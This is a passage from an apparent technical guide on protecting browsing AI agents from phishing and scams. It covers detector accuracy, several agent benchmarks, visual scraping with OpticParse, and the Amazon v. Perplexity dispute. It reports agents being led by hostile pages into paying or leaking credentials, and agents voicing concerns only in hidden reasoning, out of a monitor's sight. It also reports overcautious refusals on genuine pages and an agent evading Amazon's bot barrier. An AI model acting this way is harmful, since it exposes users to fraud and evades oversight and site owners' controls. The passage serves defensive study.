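PhishVision's figures have a similar weakness because its developer is the only person known to have tested it. Tejpal took 50 fresh phishing links from OpenPhish and reported that PhishVision caught 34 (68%), while Google Safe Browsing caught none. With so few links, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 79%, so PhishVision could miss anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half of such links.

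That interval covers only sampling error, as if the 50 links were a random sample of phishing pages. They all came from OpenPhish, which lists only a small share of phishing sites, and only ones that somebody has already found. Several of the links may also have belonged to the same campaign, in which case the sample amounts to fewer than 50 independent tests.

The zero for Safe Browsing is plausible for links this fresh, given the delays in its blocklist, but zero out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The OpticParse page on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, repeats the 34 catches but gives a figure of about 10% to 15% for Safe Browsing and VirusTotal. Tejpal does not explain the difference.

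The Manifund proposal gives no false-alarm rate. The Hugging Face page reports a small test in which PhishVision wrongly flagged one of 20 genuine login pages, a false-alarm rate of 5% (95% interval about 1% to 24%). The page calls the tests independent but names no outside tester.

Tejpal says nearly all the misses were hacked WordPress blogs. This explanation is believable, but he does not publish a count, and the Hugging Face page lists a hacked WordPress site among the catches. If the missed pages imitated known brands, comparing the brand with the domain should have caught at least some of them, so PhishVision may give too much weight to a domain's age or reputation. Tejpal plans to also check the page's HTML for hidden login forms and scripts that connect to crypto wallets. He hopes to exceed 85%, which would have required catching nine of the 16 missed pages.

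### Why most alarms can be false

A catch rate alone does not tell a developer how often to believe an alarm. Most pages that an agent opens are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate applies to a very large number of them. Suppose that an agent opens 100,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful, and that PhishVision catches 68% of the harmful ones. Assume, for illustration, a false-alarm rate of 1%:

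```
true alarms   = 100 × 0.68     = 68
misses        = 100 − 68       = 32
false alarms  = 99,900 × 0.01  = 999
```

Only 68 of the 1,067 alarms, about 6%, would be correct. At the 5% false-alarm rate from Tejpal's small test, there would be 4,995 false alarms, and just over 1% of all alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, PhishVision could flag no more than about one harmless page in 1,470.

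The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how many of the pages are phishing. In Phishpedia's original test, about half the pages were phishing, and 98.2% of the alarms were correct. If only one page in a thousand were phishing, the same catch and false-alarm rates would make about 5% of alarms correct. The PhishIntention paper reports "false-positive rates" of 6.7% and 33.3% for its field trial, which can mislead readers because these are the shares of alarms that were wrong. The detectors flagged much smaller shares of harmless pages.

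The proportion of harmful pages an agent opens depends on its work. For an agent that opens links from unsolicited email, it might be one in a hundred. If the tool still catches 68% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, about 41% of its alarms would then be correct. An agent that visits only a few company systems might go months without a correct alarm.

A 1% false-alarm rate means one interruption per hundred harmless pages, or about one in every five tasks if a task takes 20 pages. If the harness asks the user each time, the user will probably learn to approve without looking. If it blocks the page automatically, the agent fails at safe tasks. Liu and colleagues point out in their PhishIntention paper that scammers could exploit this by circulating legitimate pages that trigger false alarms, so that people stop trusting the detector before the real attack.

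### How long a scan can take

Tejpal considered a 25-second scan, which he expects developers to switch off, and a 500-millisecond scan, which sophisticated scam sites might get past. For a task with 20 pages, the slower scan would add more than eight minutes and the faster one ten seconds. PhishVision's reported median of 1.58 seconds would add about half a minute. Tejpal has not published catch rates at different speeds, so it is unclear from his figures how much protection the extra time would add.

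In PhishIntention's field trial, 138 of its 1,942 catches (7.1%) came from clicking through to another page, a step that a half-second scan would have to omit. A longer scan also leaves time for delayed scripts to run and for another visit from a different network address. Language models also take longer, and each page costs money. PhishLLM needed 3.2 seconds per page and cost about $6 per thousand pages, mostly for its Google searches.

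The harness can run a quick check on every page and save the slow scan for pages where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those that ask for a password or card number. It can start the slow scan while the model is still reading the page, and delay only the action that would submit the data. Downloads and requests to connect a wallet should also trigger the slow scan, because a page can be harmful without showing a form.

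## Whether the agent recognises fraud on its own

Some fraudulent pages will pass both the address check and the page scan. The agent then has to notice the fraud on its own while it works on the user's task. Agents are good at judging whether a page is fraudulent when asked, but they are less reliable while completing a purchase or a login.

### Judging a site and acting on it

For ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues collected reported scam addresses, recovered what they could of the pages and rebuilt 363 sites that an agent could use from start to finish. The sites include fake shops, investment schemes, rental listings and job offers, in 26 languages. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites, because an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score. Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites. A run counted as a deception if the agent took the final harmful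 step, such as confirming a payment, regardless of what it told the user afterwards.

Agents took that step in 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, 23% with Kimi K3, 26% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so a low deception rate did not come from a general refusal to act. Luna's rate slightly overstates how well it resists scams, because it also failed in another 10% of scam runs without warning the user, mostly through its own limitations. Most of the six are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. Larger ones may do better, but Wu and colleagues did not test them.

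In separate runs, the researchers asked the agents whether the site was legitimate or a scam instead of giving them the task. The agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. When given a task, they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of runs. The question raises the possibility of fraud, so the difference does not prove that the agents had recognised the scams during tasks and ignored them.

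The records of individual runs show that in 220 of the 492 runs in which the agent was deceived (45%), it mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the page would not count towards the rent, and then sent it. Another noted that it had to pay 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and paid. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its messages, so software that monitored only the messages would have missed it.

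*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (2026) describes a similar gap in a test called Scammer4U. Four models received a user's personal details, including a password and a social security number, and visited 91 fake sites. Agents submitted critical data in 66.1% of sessions where they voiced no suspicion, and still did so in 35.9% of sessions where they did. A developer therefore could not rely on an agent's suspicion to prevent leaks.

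Given the 97% figure, a developer could have the harness put the direct question to a model before the agent pays. This might catch fake shops with invented names, which brand-matching detectors miss. Only 157 of the 363 ScamWorld sites posed as another brand or merchant. The models raised few false alarms, wrongly calling between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites scams.

The catch rate would probably be lower on the open web. Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, adding one themselves on about half of the sites. A real shop that takes payment and never sends the goods may show no such sign.

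### What a one-sentence warning changes

Wu and colleagues also warned the agent, in a sentence added to the user's request, that some websites may be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models they tested this way, deceptions fell from about 25% of runs to about 1%. On payment tasks, they fell from 34% to 2%.

The warning made the agents slightly worse at legitimate tasks. The three models completed all 159 runs on legitimate sites without it, but failed five with it. That is a failure rate of 3%, though with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 7%. If an agent carried out 1,000 tasks, ten of them on scam sites, then at the measured rates the warning would prevent two or three deceptions and make about 31 legitimate tasks fail. Many users would accept that if a failure only meant finishing the purchase themselves.

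Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. In 77 runs the agent went from being deceived to giving a warning, but in 61 it went the other way. The agents apparently needed a reminder to look for fraud, and higher stakes alone were not enough.

Longer guidance can also help. The password-manager company 1Password gave models a 1,200-word security document and reported that critical failures in its test fell from 65 to 2. The company wrote both the document and the test, so the guidance may work better in the test's scenarios than against real attacks. Scammers could also adapt to a widely used warning, for example by adding false evidence that the site had passed a check.

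### Why agents pay more readily than they give up passwords

In ScamWorld, agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved a payment and 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. Even after raising a concern, they continued in 328 of 1,433 payment runs and 3 of 360 runs that asked for such details or access.

The agents' explanations suggest that they often treated the user's request as permission for whatever the site added. In 317 of the 354 deceptions where the agent had expressed concern, it gave the request as its reason for continuing. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they fit the pattern. A user who asks for a product expects the agent to pay for it, so the payment itself does not look suspicious.

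The most effective scam sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. About half of the 363 sites deceived none of the models, while the most effective fifth accounted for 67% of deceptions. But some agents also accepted absurd terms. Five of the six models confirmed a $200 investment on a site that promised an 8,000% return after 450 days.

The agents paid little attention to the address. Hiding it raised the deception rate by only 2 points, and just 3.2% of the warnings cited the address alone. This does little harm when the page's text reveals the fraud, but on a well-copied login page the address may be the only clue.

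### Signing in at the wrong address

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such pages. It gave agents made-up passwords and personal records for 15 invented services, including banks, health providers and shops. Each phishing scenario was paired with a genuine one for the same service and kind of request, but with the official address and a secure connection. The phishing versions used eight tricks, such as a misspelled domain, a different domain ending, a numeric address or a certificate warning. The agents received the address, the page's text and the form fields, but no screenshot.

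The researchers counted a leak whenever an agent submitted any of the stored details to a phishing page. They counted a refusal whenever it submitted nothing on a genuine page, even if it hadn't openly declined. In one set of tests, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In another, the user asked it only to sort an inbox, where one message led to a login page.

| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in | Refusals when asked to sign in | Leaks while sorting an inbox | Refusals while sorting an inbox |
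|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The last three Llama figures are averages of the paper's results for four styles of request. Llama and Qwen are very small models, so their leak rates are weak evidence about leading systems. But a larger model was not always safer. When users asked the agents to sign in, Opus 4.8 leaked more often than Sonnet 5, which belongs to a smaller line of Anthropic models.

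These leak rates are far above the 2% in ScamWorld. GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in both, and its leak rate was 6% on ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites and 49.9% in CredLeakBench. The rates probably differ because ScamWorld's pages showed other signs of fraud, and because the user in CredLeakBench supplied the link and told the agent to sign in. An agent that withholds a password on a suspicious page may therefore still enter it on a convincing copy of a real one.

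While sorting an inbox, every model leaked less but left many more genuine requests unfinished. The refusal rate may overstate this problem, because the user had not asked the agent to sign in anywhere. An agent that reported a genuine message and left the login to the user may have acted sensibly. The leaks are harder to excuse, because the task did not call for a login.

### What the official address adds

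Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on user requests to sign in to phishing and genuine sites. Without security guidance, it leaked in 71.9% of the phishing cases and refused 25.0% of the genuine ones. When they supplied the official domain and told the model to compare it with the page's, leaks fell to 22.4% and refusals to 1.6%. General advice to act safely barely helped, leaving leaks at 70.3% and refusals at 21.9%.

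Giving the agent the official domain reduces both errors because the agent can then confirm a genuine page as well as reject a fake. Without it, the agent had no reliable way to tell whether the invented bank used kestrel-credit.example or kestrel-credit.invalid. A model might have learned a famous bank's domain in training, but it would probably have to guess a local firm's.

A cautious user could not make up for the missing information. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the site before signing in, its leak rate fell to 9.4%, from 59.9% with a neutral request, but its refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%. This is a much larger loss than the 3% from ScamWorld's warning, probably because the agent often had nothing to check the address against.

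Agents often overlooked the lack of encryption, even on the official domain. Some test pages had the correct host name but an address beginning with "http" instead of "https", so someone on the same network could read or alter what the agent sent. When users asked them to sign in, the seven models leaked on 81% to 94% of these pages. The paper's main text gives 51.6% for Opus 4.8, which averages 90.6% when asked to sign in and 12.5% while sorting an inbox. On misspelled domains, Opus leaked in 9.4% of cases when asked to sign in.

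An unencrypted page on the right host is usually less dangerous than a fake site, because the attacker must also be able to intercept the connection. The paper's detailed results imply that excluding those pages lowers the leak rate in sign-in cases from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave agents a tool that compared an address with the official domain. Both Claude models then leaked the password in 12.5% of cases. Unencrypted pages also made up 12.5% of the phishing cases, so these models may have leaked only on those. Llama still leaked it in 62.5% of cases. The model decided whether to use the tool and could submit the password whatever the result.

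### After the agent has rejected a link

A phishing email may concern something the user really needs to do, such as paying a bill. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested whether agents could ignore the fake link and sign in at the official site without leaking anything. The agents could find that site's address in either the user's account records or an earlier genuine email.

Across 672 cases, the success rate ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini succeeded more often when the account record contained the full sign-in address (38.1%) than when the model had to find the domain in an old email (17.3%). This is another reason for developers to store the address with the login.

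Opus's zero is not as bad as it looks. In 722 of 768 runs, some of which had no safe route to the official site, it referred the matter to someone else instead of signing in. Many users would prefer that to an agent trying another login page by itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignored the request in 559 runs, which could leave the user unaware that a bill was due.

### Pages that make an unnecessary step look necessary

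A scam page can also make a login seem necessary. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, copied 80 real webpages and added a pop-up that presented logging in as required to continue. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. Across the four models tested in Browser Use, agents followed the false login link in an average of 93% of runs and entered sensitive details in 86%.

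The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old, so current ones may be more cautious. But getting better at completing tasks could also make the problem worse. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most likely to complete the form after following the link. The researchers had also given the agent the sensitive details. In an isolated session without those details, the agent could not have given them away.

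In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of persuasion, which they call AgentBait. They created 500 tasks and ran them on five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o. The pages in these tasks encouraged agents to grant permissions, download files or disclose data, and succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average. The success rate was 80.9% for permission requests, such as camera access, and 56.4% for requests for highly sensitive data, such as card numbers.

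The most successful lures fitted the user's task or appeared to come from a trusted organisation. Each type worked in about 76% of runs, compared with 62.6% for urgent demands. In a smaller experiment, the user asked the agent to register for a course, and the page contained an unsafe extra step. Agents completed the step in 55.0% of runs when the page gave no reason, and in 78.4% when the page described it as part of registering for that course. When the page named a different course, they did so in 48.4%.

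Safety instructions built into the frameworks gave little protection. LiteWebAgent told its model to stay within the current task, yet it had the highest average attack success rate, at 72.0%. SUPERVISOR, the defence proposed in the same study, checks each action before the browser performs it. It works out from the user's request which kinds of action and data the task allows, and compares the page with known facts, such as an employer's correct address. It then blocks actions that conflict with those limits or facts.

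SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% relative to no defence. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%, and tasks took 7.7% longer on average. SUPERVISOR uses a language model to interpret buttons, forms and facts, so it can make some of the same mistakes as the agent. Its developers did not test it against an attacker who adapts the attack to get past it.

### Manipulative design on genuine sites

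A genuine company can also mislead an agent. Its site may use "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding a recurring charge or making it hard to decline an extra. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) cites a consumer-protection review that found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops. A blocklist or phishing detector would probably not flag most such shops.

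In ScamWorld, agents went ahead in 26% of runs on sites with a subscription trap, a type of hidden charge. In another run, the agent read the small print for an online course sold as a one-time purchase, found a membership costing $29 a month, and stopped before paying.

A chart alone can be misleading. If its vertical axis starts just below the lowest value, a trivial difference between two products looks large. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks with the same available actions and scoring, changing only the chart from a clear version to a misleading one. This isolates the chart's effect on what the agent does. Misleading charts also matter for visual scraping, because a model can read a picture accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

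Sites can also combine several patterns. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) uses 68 test cases with two to four patterns active at once, and counts the site as successful if any one pattern works. For example, an agent that declines an unwanted membership may still accept an unwanted add-on at checkout.

### Matching each secret to its destination in code

Developers can protect passwords with a simple rule: compare the destination with a trusted record before releasing the secret, and have ordinary code make the comparison. Password managers already store an address with each login. When the agent reaches a login form, the harness can read the address from the browser, compare its protocol and host name with the stored ones, and fill in the password itself. For the invented bank, the results would be:

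```
trusted record:  https://kestrel-credit.example

https://kestrel-credit.example/login   match: fill in
https://kestrel-credit.invalid/login   wrong host: withhold
http://kestrel-credit.example/login    not encrypted: withhold
```

The model can ask for a login but never receives the password, so no page can persuade it to type that password elsewhere. The comparison would stop all eight tricks in CredLeakBench if the code also withheld the password after a certificate warning. Ahmed and colleagues did not test an enforced rule like this. The closest thing they tested was a written policy instructing the model to release data only on the official domain. With that policy, Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate while sorting an inbox fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its refusal rate rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

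The trusted address must come from a source other than the message or page being checked, such as an earlier sign-in or the user. Some companies use a separate domain for logins, so one record may need several addresses. A new service has no record, so the user should approve the first login. The rule also fails if an attacker has taken over the genuine site, because the address still matches.

Names, phone numbers and home addresses are harder to protect because many legitimate sites need them, so there is no single correct destination. Agents gave such personal information to AgentBait pages in 72.0% of runs.

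Payments need a different comparison, because a shop the user has never visited has no trusted record. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the important terms of a transaction before the final step. The harness could compare the total, the recipient and any recurring charge with what the user approved. This would catch a fee or subscription added at checkout, but not a fake shop that charges the advertised price and never delivers.

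## Extracting data from screenshots

The harness has to read a checkout total correctly before it can compare that total with the amount the user approved. Most scrapers extract such values from the page's code. A visual scraper takes a screenshot of the page and uses a vision-language model to read the value from it.

### From an address to a set of fields

The scraper opens the page in a headless browser, an ordinary browser running without a window. The browser runs the page's scripts, so the screenshot can include prices and reviews that load after the initial code.

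The scraper then waits for the page to stop changing, because a screenshot taken too early may show an empty box where the price should be. It might wait until the browser has requested nothing new for half a second, or until two screenshots taken a second apart look the same. An advertisement may never stop moving or making requests, so the scraper also needs a time limit.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated this problem with software placed between web agents and websites. Delaying a page's scripts by ten seconds made some images and buttons look broken or missing. The researchers expected an agent to notice and reload the page. Over 112 tasks, GPT-4o reloaded 46 times and GPT-OSS, which cannot read images, only 15 times. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the lack of screenshots, but GPT-OSS is also a small model, so the test cannot separate the two causes.

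Next, the scraper scrolls down the page and takes overlapping screenshots. It has to scroll because many sites load products and images only as the visitor approaches them. A single tall screenshot is simpler, but model providers often shrink large images, which can make small digits unreadable. The scraper also has to click tabs and "show more" buttons to capture the content behind them, and in a logged-in session, a wrong click could change something in the user's account.

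The scraper sends the pictures to the model with a list of named fields. For a product page, the list might be:

```
name              text
current_price     number, or "not shown"
currency          GBP, EUR or USD
price_as_printed  the exact characters on the page
in_stock          yes, no, or "not shown"
```

Ordinary code then checks the answer, for example that the price is a number and matches the printed characters. If a check fails, the scraper can capture the page again or pass the case to a person.

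OpticParse does much the same on its own servers. The developer gives it a web address and asks in plain English for the data, such as the price and limits of each subscription plan. According to OpticParse's page on Hugging Face, the service opens the address in a headless browser, takes a high-resolution screenshot and has a vision-language model read it. It can return the result as Markdown, a simple text format.

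The page's sample code calls PhishVision first and runs the extraction unless the verdict is "MALICIOUS". If PhishVision returned an error with no verdict, the code would still run the extraction. A safer version would continue only after a verdict of "safe".

### One product page, read four ways

Suppose that an invented shop sells a copper kettle for £79. It cuts the price to £64, and its developers rename the price element at the same time:

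```
before:  <span class="price">£79.00</span>

after:   <span class="amt-a">£79.00</span>
         <span class="amt-b">£64.00</span>
         <a href="/delivery">Delivery from £4.50</a>
```

The shop's style sheet, which controls the page's appearance, puts a line through £79.00 and shows £64.00 in large red type. The four methods would give these results:

| Method | What it finds | Price it returns |
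|---|---|---|
| Code selector (a rule that looks for the element named "price") | No element with that name | None |
| Accessibility tree | Two text entries, "£79.00" and "£64.00", and a delivery link | Either one, since nothing marks the first as old |
| Conversion to plain text | "£79.00 £64.00 Delivery from £4.50" | Either one, for the same reason |
| Screenshot | A crossed-out £79.00 beside a large £64.00 | £64.00, if the model reads it correctly |

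A model given the tree or the plain text would probably guess £64.00, because shops usually print the old price first. That guess could easily be wrong on a page where the second price was for members only.

The selector fails visibly, as in the crashes that led Tejpal to build OpticParse. A looser rule, such as "take the first amount in pounds", would be worse because it would return £79.00 without an error, and the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks.

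Renaming an element in the page's code does not affect a screenshot, but a new cookie banner can cover the price, or a redesign can move it behind a tab. A model can also misread characters in a screenshot, while a selector copies them exactly from the code, so the code is a better source for order numbers, product codes and web addresses.

Many shops also include structured data in their pages so that search engines can display the price. This data labels each value and often survives a redesign. A developer should look for it, or for an official data service, before trying any of the four methods. The structured data can be out of date, so it is still worth comparing with the visible price.

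### Cost and speed

A selector costs almost nothing to run, but a developer has to repair it after a site redesign. Visual scraping needs less maintenance, but there is a charge for every page. OpticParse lists a price of $0.008 per request through an online marketplace and $0.05 for agents that pay automatically in cryptocurrency. At those prices, reading 10,000 pages would cost $80 or $500.

In Tejpal's test in September 2026, OpticParse averaged 38.8 seconds per page, with a range of 32.3 to 42.7. He says traditional scrapers take about two seconds. Reading 10,000 pages one after another would therefore take about four and a half days with OpticParse and under six hours with a traditional scraper. Running many browsers at once would be faster but require more memory. OpticParse is advertised as responding in under 350 milliseconds, but that figure presumably refers to the marketplace's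 gateway and not to a complete extraction.

Tejpal argues that background agents need accuracy more than speed. This is reasonable for a nightly price survey, but not when a user is waiting at a checkout. His scraper also took longer on every test page than the 25-second security check he expects developers to switch off.

A developer can combine the methods by using selectors first and a screenshot only when the selectors fail. If they fail on 2% of pages, the average time per page is about 2.8 seconds, and 10,000 pages cost at most $10 in OpticParse fees. This works only if the validation rules detect the failures, and they would not detect a wrong price that is plausible.

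OpticParse claims to cut token use by 96%. This figure appears to compare the cleaned text that the agent receives with the full HTML of the scraped page. It does not seem to include the tokens the vision model uses to process the screenshot, and OpticParse's page does not explain how it calculated the figure.

### How accurate the readings are

Tejpal's accuracy test covered four pages: Cloudflare's plans, Stripe's prices, the front page of Hacker News and GitHub's list of trending projects. OpticParse passed on all four, for a reported success rate of 100%. With only four pages, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 51%. The published results list a pass for each page but don't count the individual fields, so they don't show how often the model misread one.

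The more fields a record has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a scraper reads each field correctly 99% of the time and a record has eight fields, about 8% of records will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. To be reasonably sure that the error rate per field is below 1%, a developer needs to test about 300 fields from the sites the agent will use and find no mistakes.

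Tests of whole agents measure data extraction less directly, because an agent can read a page correctly and still choose the wrong action. Kara and colleagues ran three agents, all using GPT-4o, on three sets of tasks. They repeated the tasks with simulated network errors, which produced a delay and an error page, and with simulated server errors.

| Agent | Input | Success with no fault | With network errors | With server errors |
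|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteP, on WebArena | Accessibility tree | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Demo agent, on REAL | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager agent, on WebVoyager | Screenshot and simplified HTML | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

The lower rows show that agents with screenshots were still vulnerable to loading faults. The scores in those rows are higher, but the tasks differed, so this is not evidence that screenshots help. The WebVoyager agent coped better with server errors, probably because its harness sent it to Google whenever a page failed.

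Instructing the WebVoyager agent to refresh the page after an error restored its success rate to 41% for both faults. On REAL, the same instruction lowered the success rate under network errors from 4.5% to 3.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may recover more often without being told to refresh.

The best input also depends on the task. In Ji and Kim's phishing test, screenshots worked best for recognising brands, but that result does not show how reliably a model copies a price from a screenshot.

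### Typical errors and how to catch them

A model may misread a digit and report the kettle's £64.00 price as £84.00. A type rule would accept this because it is a number, and so would a range rule that allows £5 to £500. The range rule would catch a larger mistake, such as a missing decimal point that turns £64.00 into £6,400. To catch the wrong digit, the software can search the page's code for "84.00" and reject the reading when it finds no match.

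This comparison fails when the software cannot find the price in the page's code. Some shops put the pounds and pence in separate elements, so a search for "64.00" finds nothing, and some draw the price as an image. The code may also contain text that the page does not display. Ordinary software should do the search, because giving the code to a model would expose it to any hidden instructions that the screenshot had left out.

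A model may also invent a value for a missing field. If the page doesn't give the kettle's weight, the model may supply a plausible 1.2 kg, especially if the form requires a number. Allowing "not shown" gives it a correct way to answer. Asking for the exact printed characters also helps, because software can then search the page's code for them.

Content outside the screenshot causes the opposite error. The model correctly finds no delivery charge in the picture, but the charge is further down the page or behind a tab. On a search page, the software can compare the number of products extracted with the total the site displays. For a single product, it can check whether the page's code contains a delivery section that is missing from the screenshot.

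Mix-ups between similar items are harder to catch. On a page with twelve kettles, the model may attach the steel kettle's price to the copper one. A simple search of the page's code would not catch the error, because that price does appear there. It would also miss the error if the model returned the crossed-out £79.00. The software can reduce such confusion by cropping the screenshot to one product and sending only that part to the model.

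The enlarged cut-out is also useful for a second reading. Sending the same picture to the same model may repeat the mistake, so a closer view or a different model is a better check. If the two readings disagree, the scraper should report the disagreement rather than picking one at random, especially if a payment depends on the answer.

A model that extracts a value from a screenshot does not reliably show where the value appeared. It may return only "64.00", whereas a selector identifies the element that contained the price. The scraper can request the value's position and save that part of the screenshot with the page's URL and the time. The position may be wrong, but a person can quickly check it against the saved image. Stored screenshots may contain names, addresses or account balances, so developers should limit who can open them and delete them when they are no longer needed.

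### What a screenshot does for security

A screenshot leaves out text that the page does not display, so instructions hidden only in the code cannot reach the model through the picture. That protection disappears if the harness also gives the model the HTML or the accessibility tree.

The screenshot also leaves out link destinations, so the harness should look up each one in the DOM and run the address check before clicking.

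A visual scraper can read a page accurately and still collect false information, such as the price in a fake shop or a forged claim that a payment is secure. Kara and colleagues tested agents on the 112 REAL tasks after adding a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 97.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, in 86.6%. Some agents, including one that searched for a laptop, then tried to continue their task on the wrong site, where even a perfect reading would have produced useless data.

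### Permission to read the page

Websites can state which automated visitors they accept in a file called robots.txt. For example:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

Under these rules, ExampleBot should stay away from the whole site and every other bot should avoid the account pages. The file does not block anyone, so it works only if the bot's operator chooses to obey it. It was designed for crawlers, which visit large numbers of pages to build search engines and similar collections. Developers disagree about whether it should also cover an agent that opens one page at a user's request.

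A bot wall enforces the site's choice by blocking suspected bots or giving them a puzzle. It identifies them using the signals described earlier, such as the visitor's network address, browser fingerprint and behaviour. Some scrapers respond by using residential proxies, which send requests through home internet connections so that they appear to come from ordinary households. If the site blocks one connection, the scraper switches to another.

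The rotating addresses in Tejpal's budget for PhishVision are residential proxies. This use is easy to defend because scammers have no good claim to hide their sites from a security check. But OpticParse's page also claims that the scraper bypasses bot protection on ordinary sites. The page advertises a "rate-limit-bypasser" and an "unblockable" proxy, alongside a tool for website owners who want to obstruct scrapers.

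When a scraper gets past a bot wall, the website pays to serve the pages and loses control over who uses them. It may also have to separate automated visits from human ones before it charges advertisers, as Amazon claims it does, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. If the site responds with stricter puzzles, it also becomes harder for people to use.

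Agents could identify themselves instead. Browsers send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but any program can copy another's string. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one.

The signature shows which operator sent the request, but not that the agent is safe or that the user approved the action. It also makes it easier for a site to block agents or serve them a harmful page, so an honest operator may lose access while one that disguises its agent keeps it. Signed identification is more likely to spread if websites give identified agents something in return, such as permission to read public pages at a reasonable speed.

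### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most prominent dispute over these questions concerns Perplexity's Comet, which reads pages through screenshots. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity decided not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Amazon added a technical barrier in August 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

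Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer, and only it communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The court held that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

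ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that Perplexity compared its agent to a browser feature that fills in a saved address. Amazon replied that autofill is passive, while Perplexity's servers direct how the agent moves through the store, so the agent's actions should count as Perplexity's own. The court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be responsible for the access.

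The two companies also disagree about who benefits. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) argued that the disguised agent interfered with Amazon's management of security risks and that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity responded that passwords stay on the user's device and that Amazon cares more about showing advertisements than about easier shopping (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon is developing its own shopping agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. Its security concern still has a basis, because agents do fall for fraud and a site cannot take extra care with an agent it does not recognise.

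Outside groups also took sides. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information from websites. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

The ruling gives other visual scrapers limited protection because the court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A service such as OpticParse, which opens pages on its own servers, could not make that argument. It might have a different defence for pages that anyone can read without logging in. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court doubted that the CFAA covers scraping public pages.

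The ruling also doesn't stop a website from enforcing its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in the ruling that preserves Amazon's right to enforce its terms against its users. He says users could therefore face legal claims for sending an agent to a site that forbids it. He also sees a danger in making access depend on permission, because people cannot check whether they have it for every site they open.

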